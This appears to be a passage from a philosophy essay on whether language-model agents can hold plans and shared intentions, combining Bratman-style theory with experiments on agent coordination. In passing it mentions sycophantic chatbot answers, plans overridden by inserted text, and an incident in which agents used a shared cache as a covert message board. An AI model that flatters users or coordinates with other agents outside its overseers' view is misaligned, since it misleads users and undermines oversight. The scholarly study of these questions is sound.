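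The standard has to be higher for intentions, because attributing beliefs and desires to an agent may already be enough to predict everything it does. Suppose A always does whatever currently looks best for the user's goal. An observer who knows the goal and A's beliefs can then predict A's behavior, and adding that A intends to move billing before search doesn't improve the prediction. Attributing the intention becomes useful if A keeps to that order after learning that the reverse order would save two minutes. An interpretationist therefore needs evidence of stability as much as a functionalist does.

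Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds proposed in 2023 that a chatbot is best described as playing a role. On their view, when a chatbot says that it plans to do something, the plan belongs to the character, as the plan to avenge a murdered king belongs to Hamlet and not to the actor. One of their examples is a guessing game like the ones that Huang and colleagues later used. The chatbot says it has thought of an object for the user to guess, but if it is restarted from the same point, it may reveal a different object. Shanahan and colleagues conclude that the text so far leaves many characters possible, and that each new word narrows them down.

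Talk of A's intentions would then be a useful fiction. But the comparison with acting has limits. An actor has intentions of their own, such as getting through the performance, and will drop the role if the theater catches fire. Shanahan and colleagues don't suppose that a chatbot has a further self with its own intentions behind its characters. Also, when A's character switches the reads, a real database starts serving real customers.

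If there is no actor behind the character, and the character's plans guide real work for days, calling it fiction does little to help an observer predict what A will do next. The practical question is how easily the role changes. If A abandoned its plan when a message addressed it as a careless junior engineer, the plan would belong to a role that A could be persuaded to drop. If A kept its plan despite such messages, a fictionalist and an interpretationist would make the same predictions about A and differ only over whether to call the intention real.

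### Sceptics about agency

Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, grant that language models would count as agents if thinking were a matter of drawing inferences from representations. They reject that view in favor of theories that tie the mind to living bodies. On their account, an agent must meet three conditions:

- **Individuality.** It produces and maintains itself, and so distinguishes itself from its surroundings.
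- **Normativity.** Its own survival determines what is good or bad for it.
- **Interactional asymmetry.** It is the source of its dealings with its surroundings, which it regulates by those norms.

A bacterium swimming toward sugar meets all three conditions, since it makes its own membrane, needs the sugar to live, and changes direction to get it. A language model doesn't, because people build and run it, and its goals come from training and prompts. Barandiaran and Almendros allow that the harness moves an agent closer to the third condition, because what the model writes shapes what it reads later. But they still describe the result as an automaton that carries out operations people can see as having a purpose.

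But bacteria don't have plans. The conditions may describe what every agent needs, but something else has to distinguish planners from other agents, and for Bratman it is the role that plans play. Barandiaran and Almendros would have to show that plans can't play that role in a system that doesn't keep itself alive. Part of their evidence is also out of date. They write that models don't notice their own mistakes unless somebody asks, but GPT-6.1 Sol noticed without help that it had promised one lantern to two customers.

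*Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* raises a doubt that doesn't depend on whether chatbots are alive. Developers train chatbots with a reward model that scores texts, and nothing guarantees that this model consistently favors texts with a particular meaning. Suppose a user asks whether P or Q is right and adds "I think it's P." A flattering chatbot might answer "Yes, it's P" if P is right and "Yes, it's Q" if Q is right. A preference for the word "yes", rather than for agreeing with the user, would explain both answers.

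The paper is about intentions to communicate. This particular doubt is weaker for coding agents, because developers can also reward them for passing tests. But the paper's larger doubt, about whether optimizing for a score involves any commitment, would apply to them too.

### A formal definition of intending an outcome

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines a kind of intention that even a pure optimizer can have. An agent intends to cause an outcome with its action if some other action would have been just as good had it been guaranteed to cause the same outcome.

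Their example is Alice, who waters her plants so that they grow. Suppose that growth is worth 5 to her and that watering costs her 1 in effort:

- Watering is worth 5 − 1 = 4.
- Not watering is worth 0, because the plants don't grow.
- Not watering would be worth 5 if the plants were guaranteed to grow anyway.

Since 5 is at least 4, Alice intended the plants to grow. Watering also makes the path wet, which she doesn't care about. If the path were guaranteed to get wet anyway, not watering would still be worth 0, so she didn't intend to wet it.

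In the formal version, the agent chooses a policy π, which is a rule for what to do in each situation. Another available policy is π′, and Y is a set of outcomes:

expected value of π ≤ expected value of π′ when the outcomes in Y are fixed as they would be under π

The agent intends the outcomes in Y if this holds and no smaller part of Y would be enough. (The full definition also limits the guarantee to the circumstances in which the agent's action makes the difference, so that nobody intends a lucky accident.)

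The condition about smaller parts matters when someone acts for several reasons. Alice donates to a charity because she wants to help people, look good to her friends and pay less tax, and she also starts getting the charity's newsletter. Suppose each benefit is worth 4 to her and the donation costs 5. Donating is worth 12 − 5 = 7. Guaranteeing one benefit without a donation gives her only 4, but guaranteeing any two gives her 8. Each benefit belongs to some pair that is just large enough to make not donating better, so she intended all three. The newsletter belongs to no such pair, so she didn't intend it.

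Researchers usually can't see how much an agent values different outcomes, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioral version of their definition. They guarantee an outcome and check whether the agent changes its behavior. They told GPT-4 to make the user say "banana", and it responded to a question about breakfast with hints about a long yellow fruit. When the user's question already mentioned a banana, GPT-4 stopped hinting. When the question mentioned an apple instead, it kept hinting. Under the definition, GPT-4 intended the user to say "banana" and did not intend them to say "apple".

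The behavioral version can give the wrong answer when telling the model that an outcome is guaranteed also affects its behavior in other ways. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added "I already know how to make C-4." Taken literally, the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended the user to learn how to make C-4. Ward and colleagues point out that the extra sentence may have made GPT-4 recognize what the text was about, or give more weight to avoiding harm.

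The test would also work on A. If somebody else has already switched the reads and A drops the switch from its work, then A was aiming at having the reads on the new database. But Ward and colleagues define the intention with which an agent acts, and they distinguish it from an intention for the future. Suppose two agents both switch the reads at 2 a.m. One settled on that time at noon and planned the day around it. The other had no plan and worked out at 1:59 that switching was now the best thing to do. Under the definition, both intend the same outcome with the same action. Bratman's theory is about the plan that the first agent had between noon and 2 a.m. and the second lacked.

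In an appendix, Ward and colleagues argue that their definition does capture commitment, because an agent that chooses a policy has committed its future decisions. This argument works only if the agent can't choose again, whereas Bratman's planner can reopen a decision at any time. "Recalculate the best action every minute" is also a policy, and an agent that followed it would never settle on anything in advance.

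### Is the plan only text?

A printed itinerary doesn't intend anything, and A's task list could seem no different. "The Extended Mind" (Andy Clark and David Chalmers, 1998) gives the best-known reply. In their example, Inga wants to see an exhibition, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in a notebook he always carries. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he looked it up, just as Inga did before she recalled it, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her.

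They name four features of Otto's notebook that make this plausible, and an agent's plan shares some of them:

| Otto's notebook | A's task list |
|---|---|
| Otto rarely acts without consulting it when it is relevant | True if the harness feeds the list back on every turn, and less clear if the list sits far back in a long transcript |
| He can get at the information easily | True until compaction removes it |
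| He trusts what he finds in it | Mixed, since agents skip many of the steps they write down but sometimes follow notes that are out of date |
| The information is there because he once accepted it | True if A wrote the line, and false if someone else inserted it |

Clark and Chalmers doubted whether the last feature, past endorsement, was necessary. It seems more important for intentions, because settling a matter is something an agent does. If A treats an inserted line exactly as it treats the lines it wrote, its earlier decisions aren't what give its own lines their authority. A good forgery might fool Otto too, but he would object if he found out.

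Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa reject the argument about Otto altogether, because a notebook can constantly affect someone's thinking without becoming part of it. Their objection matters less for A than for Otto, since A's text has no effect until the network processes it, and nobody has to claim that the file alone intends anything. The candidate for having the intention is the file together with the network that reads it and the program that connects them, which is how Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe the residents of Smallville.

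Barandiaran and Almendros also compare a language model to Leonard in the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and regains some of his agency through notes and photographs. This helps A's case more than theirs, because Leonard clearly has intentions, and his notes are part of how he has them. But Leonard also has a few minutes of memory and wishes that don't depend on his notes, while A has its trained tendencies and whatever is in its transcript. Whether that is enough for a note to settle anything depends on how A treats the note, which experiments can examine.

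### Is the goal only the user's?

A wouldn't be moving the database if the user hadn't asked. Goldstein and Levinstein count this against agents, because the desires an interpreter would attribute to them depend so heavily on instructions.

But people also adopt goals from others. An engineer whose manager assigns the same job intends to move the database, even though the idea came from the manager. A person can also work toward someone else's goal without adopting it, like the graduate student who does rocket research and has no interest in winning the space race. Only someone who has adopted the goal would look for another way to reach it if the assigned steps didn't advance it. The student would do the next piece of research, but the engineer would find another way to move the data if the migration tool broke, as agents routinely do.

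A harder version of the objection concerns A's reasons for adopting the goal. The engineer had reasons, such as pay or pride in the work, and could have refused. Cohen and Levesque's weaker kind of goal would let A drop the job when the user stops wanting it, but that doesn't explain why A should care what the user wants. Goldstein and Levinstein's suggestion of an underlying goal of pleasing the user would explain this, if it is true.

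Some of an agent's aims come from its training and not from the current user. When a user who feared a heart attack asked GPT-4 about chewing aspirin, it told the user to call for help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended the aspirin. Ward and colleagues take this as evidence that GPT-4 intended the user to get medical help, an aim that nobody had put in the prompt. The developer chose the training, but people's aims also come partly from an upbringing they didn't choose.

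The objection is weakest for the plans that matter most to Bratman. The user wants the service moved but has no view about whether billing or search should go first, or whether the switch should happen at 2 a.m. If A settles these questions and keeps to its answers, it has chosen the means to the user's end, and the resulting commitments can't be the user's, because the user doesn't know about them.

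### What would have the intention?

If A intends to switch the reads, something must have that intention from noon until 2 a.m. Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, argue that language-model agents lack the stable identity that ordinary agents have. The model is stateless, and its output varies randomly and can change greatly with small changes in the prompt's wording. Several agents can share one model while using different stores of memory, and Perrier and Bennett find it unclear whether these are separate agents or views of a single system. They conclude that such agents have no mental states in the traditional sense, and that observers infer a state of mind from a series of outputs.

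There are at least three things in A's case that could have the intention, and each has problems.

The weights last longest, but they don't change when A decides on 2 a.m. Attributing A's intention to them would also mean attributing it to every other session that uses the model, including B if it runs on the same one.

The **run**, meaning this model working on this transcript, does change when A decides. Treating the run as the agent fits Goldstein and Levinstein's suggestion that each session is its own agent. But the run can end before 2 a.m., and compaction can remove the decision from the transcript.

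The whole harness, which includes the files, the scheduler and whichever model is running, can keep a plan after a session ends or the developer changes models. Perrier and Bennett reply that such memory is only more text for the model to read, and that the model can still depart from it.

They contrast agents with corporations, which persist because of stable legal practices, but the difference may be less sharp than they suggest. A corporation can intend to open a factory next year even if all its managers leave before then, because its records and procedures carry the plan forward. A harness has records and procedures too, although they are simpler and nobody enforces them by law.

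Attributing the intention to a larger system doesn't supply the missing roles, either. When only the scheduler still has a record of the planned 2 a.m. switch, A has lost the intention if A is the run, though one could say A still has it if A is the whole harness. Either way, A might delete the new database at midnight. An intention that can't rule out a conflicting action for several hours is a poor example of what Bratman describes.

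It may therefore be a mistake to identify the bearer first and look for its intentions afterward. Bratman has argued that plans help to make someone the same agent over time, by linking what they do now with what they decided earlier. By that standard, A and B are two agents despite sharing a model, because the line in A's list guides A's work and not B's. The standard gives no clear answer when somebody copies A's transcript at noon and runs both copies. Each copy has the line about 2 a.m., and each may try to make the switch. People can't be copied, so we have never had to decide whether the ordinary concept of intention would count this as one intention or two.

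### Failing by its own standards

Bratman's traveler accepts a standard and falls short of it by failing to arrange a way to the airport. If A forgets about the nightly cleanup job and loses the old table, the user can call that a mistake, but this doesn't show that A accepts a standard. The owner of a faulty calculator can also call a wrong sum a mistake, and the calculator accepts no standards. Barandiaran and Almendros would group A with the calculator, because nothing is at stake for A when the table disappears, whereas things can go well or badly for a bacterium because it can die.

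This is a serious objection for anyone who relies on the planning theory, because a system could show all the regularities Bratman describes and still lack the norms.

Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, argues that current models meet a limited version of the requirement. The argument starts from Akeel Bilgrami's view that a commitment is more than a tendency. Someone committed to something must be ready to criticize themselves or accept criticism when they fall short, and to try to do better. So a person can do too little about climate change and still be committed to doing more.

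Fleig-Goldstein proposes a sign of this that doesn't depend on reading minds, which the paper calls meta-reflection. A system has it, for a given goal, if it keeps doing as well as its limits allow when those limits change. The best rule for choosing chess moves when a program can look five moves ahead may be a poor one when it can look fifty ahead. A program that kept the old rule after getting more computing power would lack meta-reflection. Misleading information can also be a limit. When a user insisted that 3 + 3 is 7, GPT-3 would often agree, while GPT-4 still answered 6. Fleig-Goldstein counts this as a real but bounded commitment to rational norms. Some image generators, by contrast, drew an elephant when asked for a room without one, apologized, and drew another.

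The approach also counts one system as more committed than another if the conditions that make it fail are only some of those that make the other fail. Suppose A stops protecting the old table only after compaction, while another agent stops after compaction and also when the user complains about disk space. A is more committed. If the other agent stopped only when the user complained, neither would be more committed.

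Fleig-Goldstein argues that this capacity is both necessary and sufficient for commitment, and that it covers Bratman's intentions, since keeping a plan going requires adapting to obstacles and filling it in requires using new opportunities. The necessity claim is plausible, because someone who drops a plan at the first difficulty was barely committed to it. Sufficiency is harder to accept. A conventional chess program may adjust the depth of its search to the time it has left, and so do about as well as its limits allow. Since the experimenter picks the goal by which a system is judged, the program would have a commitment to winning, though a narrowly bounded one. Yet most people would say that the program doesn't fail by its own standards when it loses.

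Fleig-Goldstein's best answer is an example of two vegans who would both eat meat if they were starving on an island. One thinks this would be wrong, and the other thinks veganism has an exception for survival. More willpower would help the first refuse the meat but make no difference to the second. Their different standards show up in how they respond when someone removes an obstacle, such as weak willpower.

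An experimenter could look for something similar in A. After A has lost the old table, the experimenter tells it what happened and watches its next few jobs. If A starts looking for cleanup jobs without being told to, and repairs its plan when it finds one, it behaves as if losing the table had been a failure, which it doesn't do if it apologizes and then does the same thing again. A can learn this lesson only if its transcript or a file preserves it. Many people would treat an agent that changed in this way as having standards, but a sceptic could still reply that it has only become better at meeting the user's standards.

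### What experiments could settle

Each of these disputes has a part that experiments can decide and a part that depends on what an intention is:

| Dispute | What experiments could show | What they would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| The plan is only text | Whether A's own plan has more authority than the same words from elsewhere | Whether a file can be part of a mind |
| The goal is the user's | Whether A keeps to means that it chose, and drops them when the user's need ends | Whether adopting a goal requires having some goals of one's own |
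| A is playing a role | Whether the plan survives changes of wording and persona | Whether a stable character's intentions are real |
| Nothing lasting has the intention | Which parts of the system A needs in order to carry out its plan | Which of those parts make up the agent |
| A has no norms of its own | Whether A finds and repairs its failures unprompted, and does better afterward | Whether those failures are faults for A |

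The experiments matter most to functionalists and interpretationists, because their views make the question depend on the results. On those views, a bad result would count heavily against A. Good planning by a language model would not change Barandiaran and Almendros's minds about it, since their conditions concern how a system exists. Their assessment would be different for a system that had to maintain itself.

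Goldstein and Levinstein also disagree with Fleig-Goldstein about how much researchers can learn by looking inside a model. Goldstein and Levinstein are optimistic because researchers have complete access to a model's internal activity, which they lack for people. Fleig-Goldstein thinks that identifying beliefs or desires this way will remain infeasible for the foreseeable future. Probes for what a model takes to be true have failed on changes as basic as adding "not" to a sentence, and telling whether a system wants, expects or fears something is harder still. Intervention tests require less, because they don't need a general method for reading A's attitudes.

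Goldstein and Levinstein also mention the possibility that language models differ so much from other minds that there is no fact about whether existing concepts apply to them. People developed the concept of intention for agents that nearly always have a single body, a continuous memory and personal concerns. A has some of what usually goes with an intention and lacks the rest. If the concept doesn't determine which of these features matter, we could learn more about what A does from further experiments, but we would still have to decide whether to call it intending.

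## What this means for shared intention between agents

A and B seem to have intentions in some respects and not in others. Because Bratman builds a shared intention out of individual ones, any intention A and B share could have the same gaps. Other philosophers rely less on individual intentions, and one argues that two people can share an intention that neither has personally.

### Intending that we do something

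Bratman's account requires each agent to intend that A and B move the order service. This intention differs from A's intention to switch the reads, because B does part of the work of moving the service.

In *How To Share An Intention*, Velleman (1997) objects that such an intention seems impossible. An intention settles a question that is up to the agent. It tends to bring the outcome about, and the agent treats the outcome as settled. Neither is true of a goal. An academic can have the goal of winning a fellowship but can't intend to win it, because a committee decides who gets it.

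Suppose two people are about to lift a heavy sofa. If each intends that they lift it, each treats their own decision as settling what both will do. But if one person has settled that, nothing is left for the other to settle, so the two intentions would require, in Velleman's words, "more discretion than there is to go around". A boss can intend that "we" will do something because the employees follow orders, and a lead agent could do the same if the other agents always followed its instructions. But then the lead agent would be deciding for everyone, and the agents wouldn't share an intention.

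Bratman replies by making the two intentions depend on each other. One person can intend that they both lift the sofa if she can rely on the other to respond by intending the same and lifting his end. Her intention then settles the matter, because the sofa will go up if she has it and stay down if she doesn't. The other person is still free to refuse, and she only expects that he won't. Velleman accepts in a note that this refutes the objection. He keeps a milder complaint, that intentions about "we" only restate the puzzle of how two people settle one question, though in a form that Bratman can solve.

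For A, the reply depends on a chain of events:

1. A intends that the two of them move the service, and B learns this.
2. B responds by intending the same.
3. B's intention lasts until B's part is due.
4. B does its part.

Step 3 requires B's intention to be stable, and step 4 requires it to control what B does. If B's agreement in the morning is weak evidence of what B will do in the afternoon, A's intention can't settle whether the move happens. A then has at most a goal, like the academic who hopes for the fellowship.

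A could still be wrong about B. Alonso (2017), in *Intending, Settling, and Relying*, distinguishes the claim that people can intend only what they can in fact settle from the claim that they can intend only what they take themselves to settle, and thinks philosophers mostly mean the second. They usually add that the person must believe the intention will lead to the outcome. Alonso replaces this belief with reliance, so A could plan around B's tests without being convinced that B will finish them. But Bratman's fuller conditions require the two intentions actually to depend on each other, so A can't share an intention with B just by mistakenly relying on B.

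*Prediction, Authority, and Entitlement in Shared Activity* (Roth 2014) challenges the idea that predicting a partner's actions solves the problem. Roth worries that someone who settles what their partner will do compromises the partner's autonomy. With A and B, the more basic difficulty is that the predictions might not come true.

### Two agents that each follow through 80% of the time

Suppose two agents each do their deferred part 80% of the time, which is better than most agents did in the simulated week. If their failures are independent, both do their parts in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of jobs. With three such agents, all three do their parts in 51% of jobs.

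Failures may not be independent if A and B run on the same model. If that model tends not to look for results in a folder, both agents may miss the same kind of cue. With p as each agent's success rate and ρ as the correlation between their successes,

chance that both succeed = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

| Correlation | Both do their parts | Only one does | Neither does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 64% | 32% | 4% |
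| 0.5 | 72% | 16% | 12% |
| 1 (always succeed or fail together) | 80% | 0% | 20% |

Failing together makes joint success more likely, but it also means that neither agent can catch the other's mistake. Suppose that an agent that has done its part notices half the time that its partner hasn't, and that a reminder then always works. Both agents in the independent pair would do their parts unprompted in 64% of jobs, and reminders would fix another 16%, for a total of 80%, the same as the pair that always fails together. If the agents noticed more often, the independent pair would do better. The kind of failure matters too. If neither agent acts, the shop keeps running on the old database, but if A switches the reads and B hasn't changed the code, customers get errors.

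Using one model for both agents can also make their intentions look as if they depend on each other when they don't. Two copies with similar instructions might adopt and drop a plan at the same time because the same weights respond the same way to the same situation. A could then predict B quite accurately, but Bratman's reply requires A's intention to lead B to act, and here it would not. An experimenter could check by making A drop the plan and telling B in only some runs. If B's intention depends on A's, B should reconsider only when it finds out.

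### Less demanding accounts

Young children seem to cooperate intentionally long before they can reason well about other minds, a skill that standard accounts of shared intention typically require. Elisabeth Pacherie's *Intentional joint agency* (2013) therefore proposes a modest notion, "shared intention lite", that doesn't presuppose that skill.

Pacherie's notion of shared intention helps language-model agents less than it helps children, because A and B can write fluently about what the other knows and plans. They are weaker at sticking to a decision through hours of other work. Her notion is still a kind of shared intention, so it leaves open whether either agent intends anything.

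Salomone-Sehr (2023), in *How to be minimalist about shared agency*, argues that people can act together without a shared intention. On this view, they act together if and only if their activities conform to a common plan and the plan helps explain why they all conform to it. If a dictatorial choreographer designs a ballet for a company of narcissists, each of whom would happily dance alone and intends only to perform their own steps, the dancers share no intention but still perform the ballet together. Two strangers who happen to pick up bottles on the same beach on the same day don't clean it together in this sense, because no plan explains why they are both there.

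A participant doesn't even need to know about the plan. Some subway stations put footprint stickers on the floor to keep crowds from colliding. A commuter who just wants to step on the stickers helps carry out the station's plan.

If the user wrote one plan for the database move and gave each agent its part, A and B could therefore act together without sharing an intention or even knowing about each other. Nearly all the doubts about whether their intentions last, or rule out other options, would stop mattering. But Salomone-Sehr still requires each participant to do something intentionally under some description, as the commuter intentionally steps on the stickers, and Barandiaran and Almendros might deny that A does anything intentionally. Salomone-Sehr suggests that a similar analysis could cover the collective behavior of animals such as honeybees, with a plan for behavior in place of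 a plan of action. That version could apply to A and B whether or not they are agents.

Asarnow, in *Shared Agency without Shared Intention*, asks how much agents can do together without plan-like intentions. Asarnow imagines a simple creature and adds abilities one at a time. The first creature has beliefs and desires but no desires about what others do, so two of them can only act side by side. The second also wants both of them to do the activity, which may lead one to help the other. The third also has beliefs and desires about the other's mind. It can want the other to take part willingly, which excludes cases like mafiosi who plan to kidnap each other, and it can want not to interfere with what the other wants.

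Two such creatures walking down Fifth Avenue can meet a counterpart of each of Bratman's conditions. But their desires could change at any moment, so Asarnow adds volitions, short-lived decisions to act now or very soon that the creature can be irrational to abandon. The creatures also can't plan ahead together, even for a party. Asarnow replies that some human cases don't involve planning ahead either. In one of Bratman's examples, two people meet by chance at 65th Street, walk and chat, and part at 59th Street. Asarnow argues that if they count as walking together, so do the creatures.

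This result fits short exchanges between language-model agents. Reasoning that a model writes just before it acts can direct the action, much as a volition does, so two agents fixing a bug by trading quick messages might share agency without any future-directed intentions. But moving a database over a day and a night requires the planning that Asarnow leaves out. Asarnow's creatures also have to want the joint activity to happen, which again raises the question of whether A wants anything or only serves the user's goal.

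Butterfill suspects that these philosophers are not all explaining the same thing. In some theories one intention can belong to two people, in others the group is an agent, and in others shared intention reduces to individual attitudes. Butterfill argues that each kind of theory correctly describes some cases, partly because people can act on a theory. Two people might become convinced that they jointly hold a single intention to cook dinner. If they then try to meet the standards such an intention would impose, the theory shapes what they do, even if they were wrong at first.

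Developers could likewise tell A and B that they hold one intention between them. Butterfill contrasts people who try to live by a theory with bread dough, which rises as a theory predicts but has no view about the theory. An experimenter could test which the agents resemble by checking whether each objects when the other breaks the plan and whether each corrects its own lapses. Doubts about individual commitment also matter here, because living by a theory means holding to it over time.

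Butterfill also warns against treating coordination as proof of joint action. Two unfriendly people washing dishes in a cramped kitchen may carefully anticipate each other's movements without washing the dishes together.

### Accounts that don't reduce shared intention

Searle thinks no collection of ordinary individual intentions amounts to a collective one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells his case of business-school graduates who have all read Adam Smith. Each intends to pursue their own interests and thereby do their part in helping humanity. Even if they all know this about one another, they don't help humanity together. Searle concludes that people who act together have a basic kind of intention with the form "we are doing this".

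Each of these we-intentions is still a state of one individual and doesn't require a partner. Someone could have the intention "we are pushing the car" when the supposed helper is only stretching before a run or is a hallucination. If A has no states that settle what it will do, it has no we-intentions either, so the doubts about individual agents apply fully to Searle's view. Even if A and B both had we-intentions, Searle doesn't explain how those intentions would have to be related for the agents to share one.

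Gilbert, by contrast, holds that a shared intention doesn't require matching personal ones. In *Shared intention and personal intentions*, Gilbert (2009) describes Ned and Olive, who agree to hike to the top of a hill. On the way up, Ned privately decides to go only halfway and says nothing yet. When someone asks Olive how far they intend to go, she says to the top. Gilbert thinks she is right, and would be even if she too had secretly decided to stop halfway.

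Gilbert also argues from agreements. If one person says "Shall we go to the library this afternoon?" and the other says "Sure", she holds that they now share an intention to go. Bratman had pointed out that an agreement doesn't guarantee that either person intends to keep it, and concluded that an agreement isn't enough for a shared intention. Gilbert accepts the point but concludes instead that a shared intention can exist without personal ones.

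On Gilbert's account, the two people have a joint commitment to intend something as a body, and neither can cancel it alone. In another of Gilbert's examples, Queenie and Rom are walking to town to shop when Queenie announces that she is going no further. Rom is likely to think that she can't just decide that. He would have reacted differently if she had asked whether he minded. According to the encyclopedia, some people find this account too strict because it doesn't let anyone withdraw alone. Salomone-Sehr denies that obligations are necessary, since dancers could agree that nobody has to follow the choreography and still perform it together.

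If Gilbert is right, A and B might share an intention to switch the reads at 2 a.m. as soon as one proposes it and the other agrees, even if neither agent has a state that functions as an intention. The evidence about forgotten steps and missed cues would then bear on whether they carry out the shared intention, not on whether they have one. But a joint commitment requires parties who can commit themselves, and a chatbot can write "I will remind you tomorrow" when it has no way to do so. The objection that A accepts no standards of its own is therefore more serious for Gilbert's account than for the minimalist ones. A test could give A a reason to prefer 4 a.m. and check whether it asks B before changing the time when they had agreed on it, but not when A had chosen it alone.

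In Gilbert's description, each person makes a conditional commitment, and nobody is committed until everyone has made theirs. Velleman argues that such commitments can add up to a single intention that two people literally hold together. If text can be part of an agent's intention, as Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's argument suggests, a plan file that A and B both read and follow would be an unusually literal candidate for such an intention. But the file would still need to have authority over each agent, so the question of whether a written plan guides A would arise again for both.

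### Coordination through a shared memory

Agents can combine their work without any sign that they intend to. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026) ran groups of four agents, all copies of one model. Two of the agents each had half of a calculation. For example, one could add the digits of 861298 to get 34, and the other could add the digits of 659838 to get 39, but each had to report the product of the two sums, 1,326. The other two agents had ordinary arithmetic problems.

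Each agent could save and look up values in a store that its prompt described as part of its own workspace, but all four agents used the same store. No prompt mentioned other agents.

The researchers tested nine models, mostly with 50 groups each. In the original version, GPT-6 Astra agents read one another's entries in all 50 groups, and the two agents that each held half of a calculation both gave the right answer in 48. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 30 of 40 valid groups. Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro never did, mainly because their agents rarely saved their halves. When the researchers put the halves in the store beforehand, all four models tested, including Sonnet 5, found and used them in nearly every valid group.

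A follow-up varied two things for GPT-6 Astra: whether the agents really shared the store, and whether the prompt included the words "check your workspace again before submitting". Two researchers ran it on separately built systems, with 50 groups per condition on each:

| Store | Told to check again | Groups where an agent saved its half | Groups where both answers were right |
|---|---|---|---|
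| Shared | Yes | 50 and 50 | 49 and 47 |
| Shared | No | 28 and 23 | 1 and 0 |
| Private | Yes | 50 and 50 | 0 and 0 |
| Private | No | 27 and 20 | 0 and 0 |

The agents clearly succeeded together because of the shared store. But they saved their halves of a calculation about as often when no other agent could read them, which Abrahamsson and colleagues take as a sign that the agents were keeping notes for themselves. This is limited evidence, because the agents could not tell a private store from a shared one, so an agent hoping for a reader would have behaved the same way in both. The researchers also searched the reasoning of 381 agents that had read another agent's entry while working on half a calculation. Only 21 mentioned another party, and none of the 100 GPT-6 Astra agents did.

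These agents don't meet Bratman's conditions, since they had no common knowledge and apparently no intention about a "we". They may still have acted together in Salomone-Sehr's sense, if looking up a value counts as something they did intentionally. The experimenters would then be the choreographers, since they divided up the calculation.

The tasks were tiny and supplied the names under which agents saved their halves, so finding a partner's number took little ingenuity. The study also doesn't show that agents never write for each other. It started from an incident in July 2026 in which OpenAI's agents used a shared software cache as a message board to organize.

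### Guessing a number as a group

In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) had ten GPT-4.1 agents play a guessing game without exchanging messages. Each agent proposed a whole number, and the ten numbers had to add up to a hidden target. The agents didn't see one another's guesses or know how many players there were. After each round, they learned only whether the total was too high or too low.

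The game is hard for agents that all respond alike. Suppose the target is 50 and the guesses add up to 45. If all ten agents raise their guesses by 1, the total becomes 55, and if they all lower them again, they are back at 45. They succeed if five raise their guesses and five keep theirs the same, but nobody tells them who should do which.

Riedl ran 200 groups with each of three prompts. One contained only the rules, another also gave each agent a personality and background, and the third added an instruction to think about what other agents might do. The success rates did not differ significantly.

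The patterns of guesses did differ. Riedl measured how much the current guesses of three agents reveal about the group's next error. The typical value was about zero with the rules alone or with personalities, but clearly positive when agents were instructed to think about others. Agents given that instruction also settled into more distinct roles. Further analysis suggested that the instruction helped groups succeed by making their guesses more complementary, but this effect was small and only marginally significant.

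Riedl interprets the results as showing that a prompt can turn a set of agents into something more like an integrated group. He doesn't attribute human-like thinking to the agents, and notes that such patterns also arise in much simpler systems. Each agent could have reached its role by adjusting to the group's errors, without intending that the group succeed together. The study used one task and mostly one older model. Four other models gave mixed results. The smallest, Llama 3.1 8B, mostly failed to stop overshooting, and Qwen3 sometimes got stuck reasoning about what the others would do.

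A test for shared intention would have to vary what an agent knows about its partner's plans, and neither study did this. In the database move, an experimenter could tell A either that B reads A's notes or that nobody does, and see whether A writes them differently. In other runs, A could learn that B has given up on the move. If the two share an intention of Bratman's kind, A should try to bring B back or reconsider its own part, whereas an agent that was only working through its list would carry on. The experimenter should also run A and B on different models, because success between copies of one model may come from their shared weights. Abrahamsson and colleagues cite work by Hayler and colleagues in which leading agents coordinated well with copies of themselves but poorly with other models.
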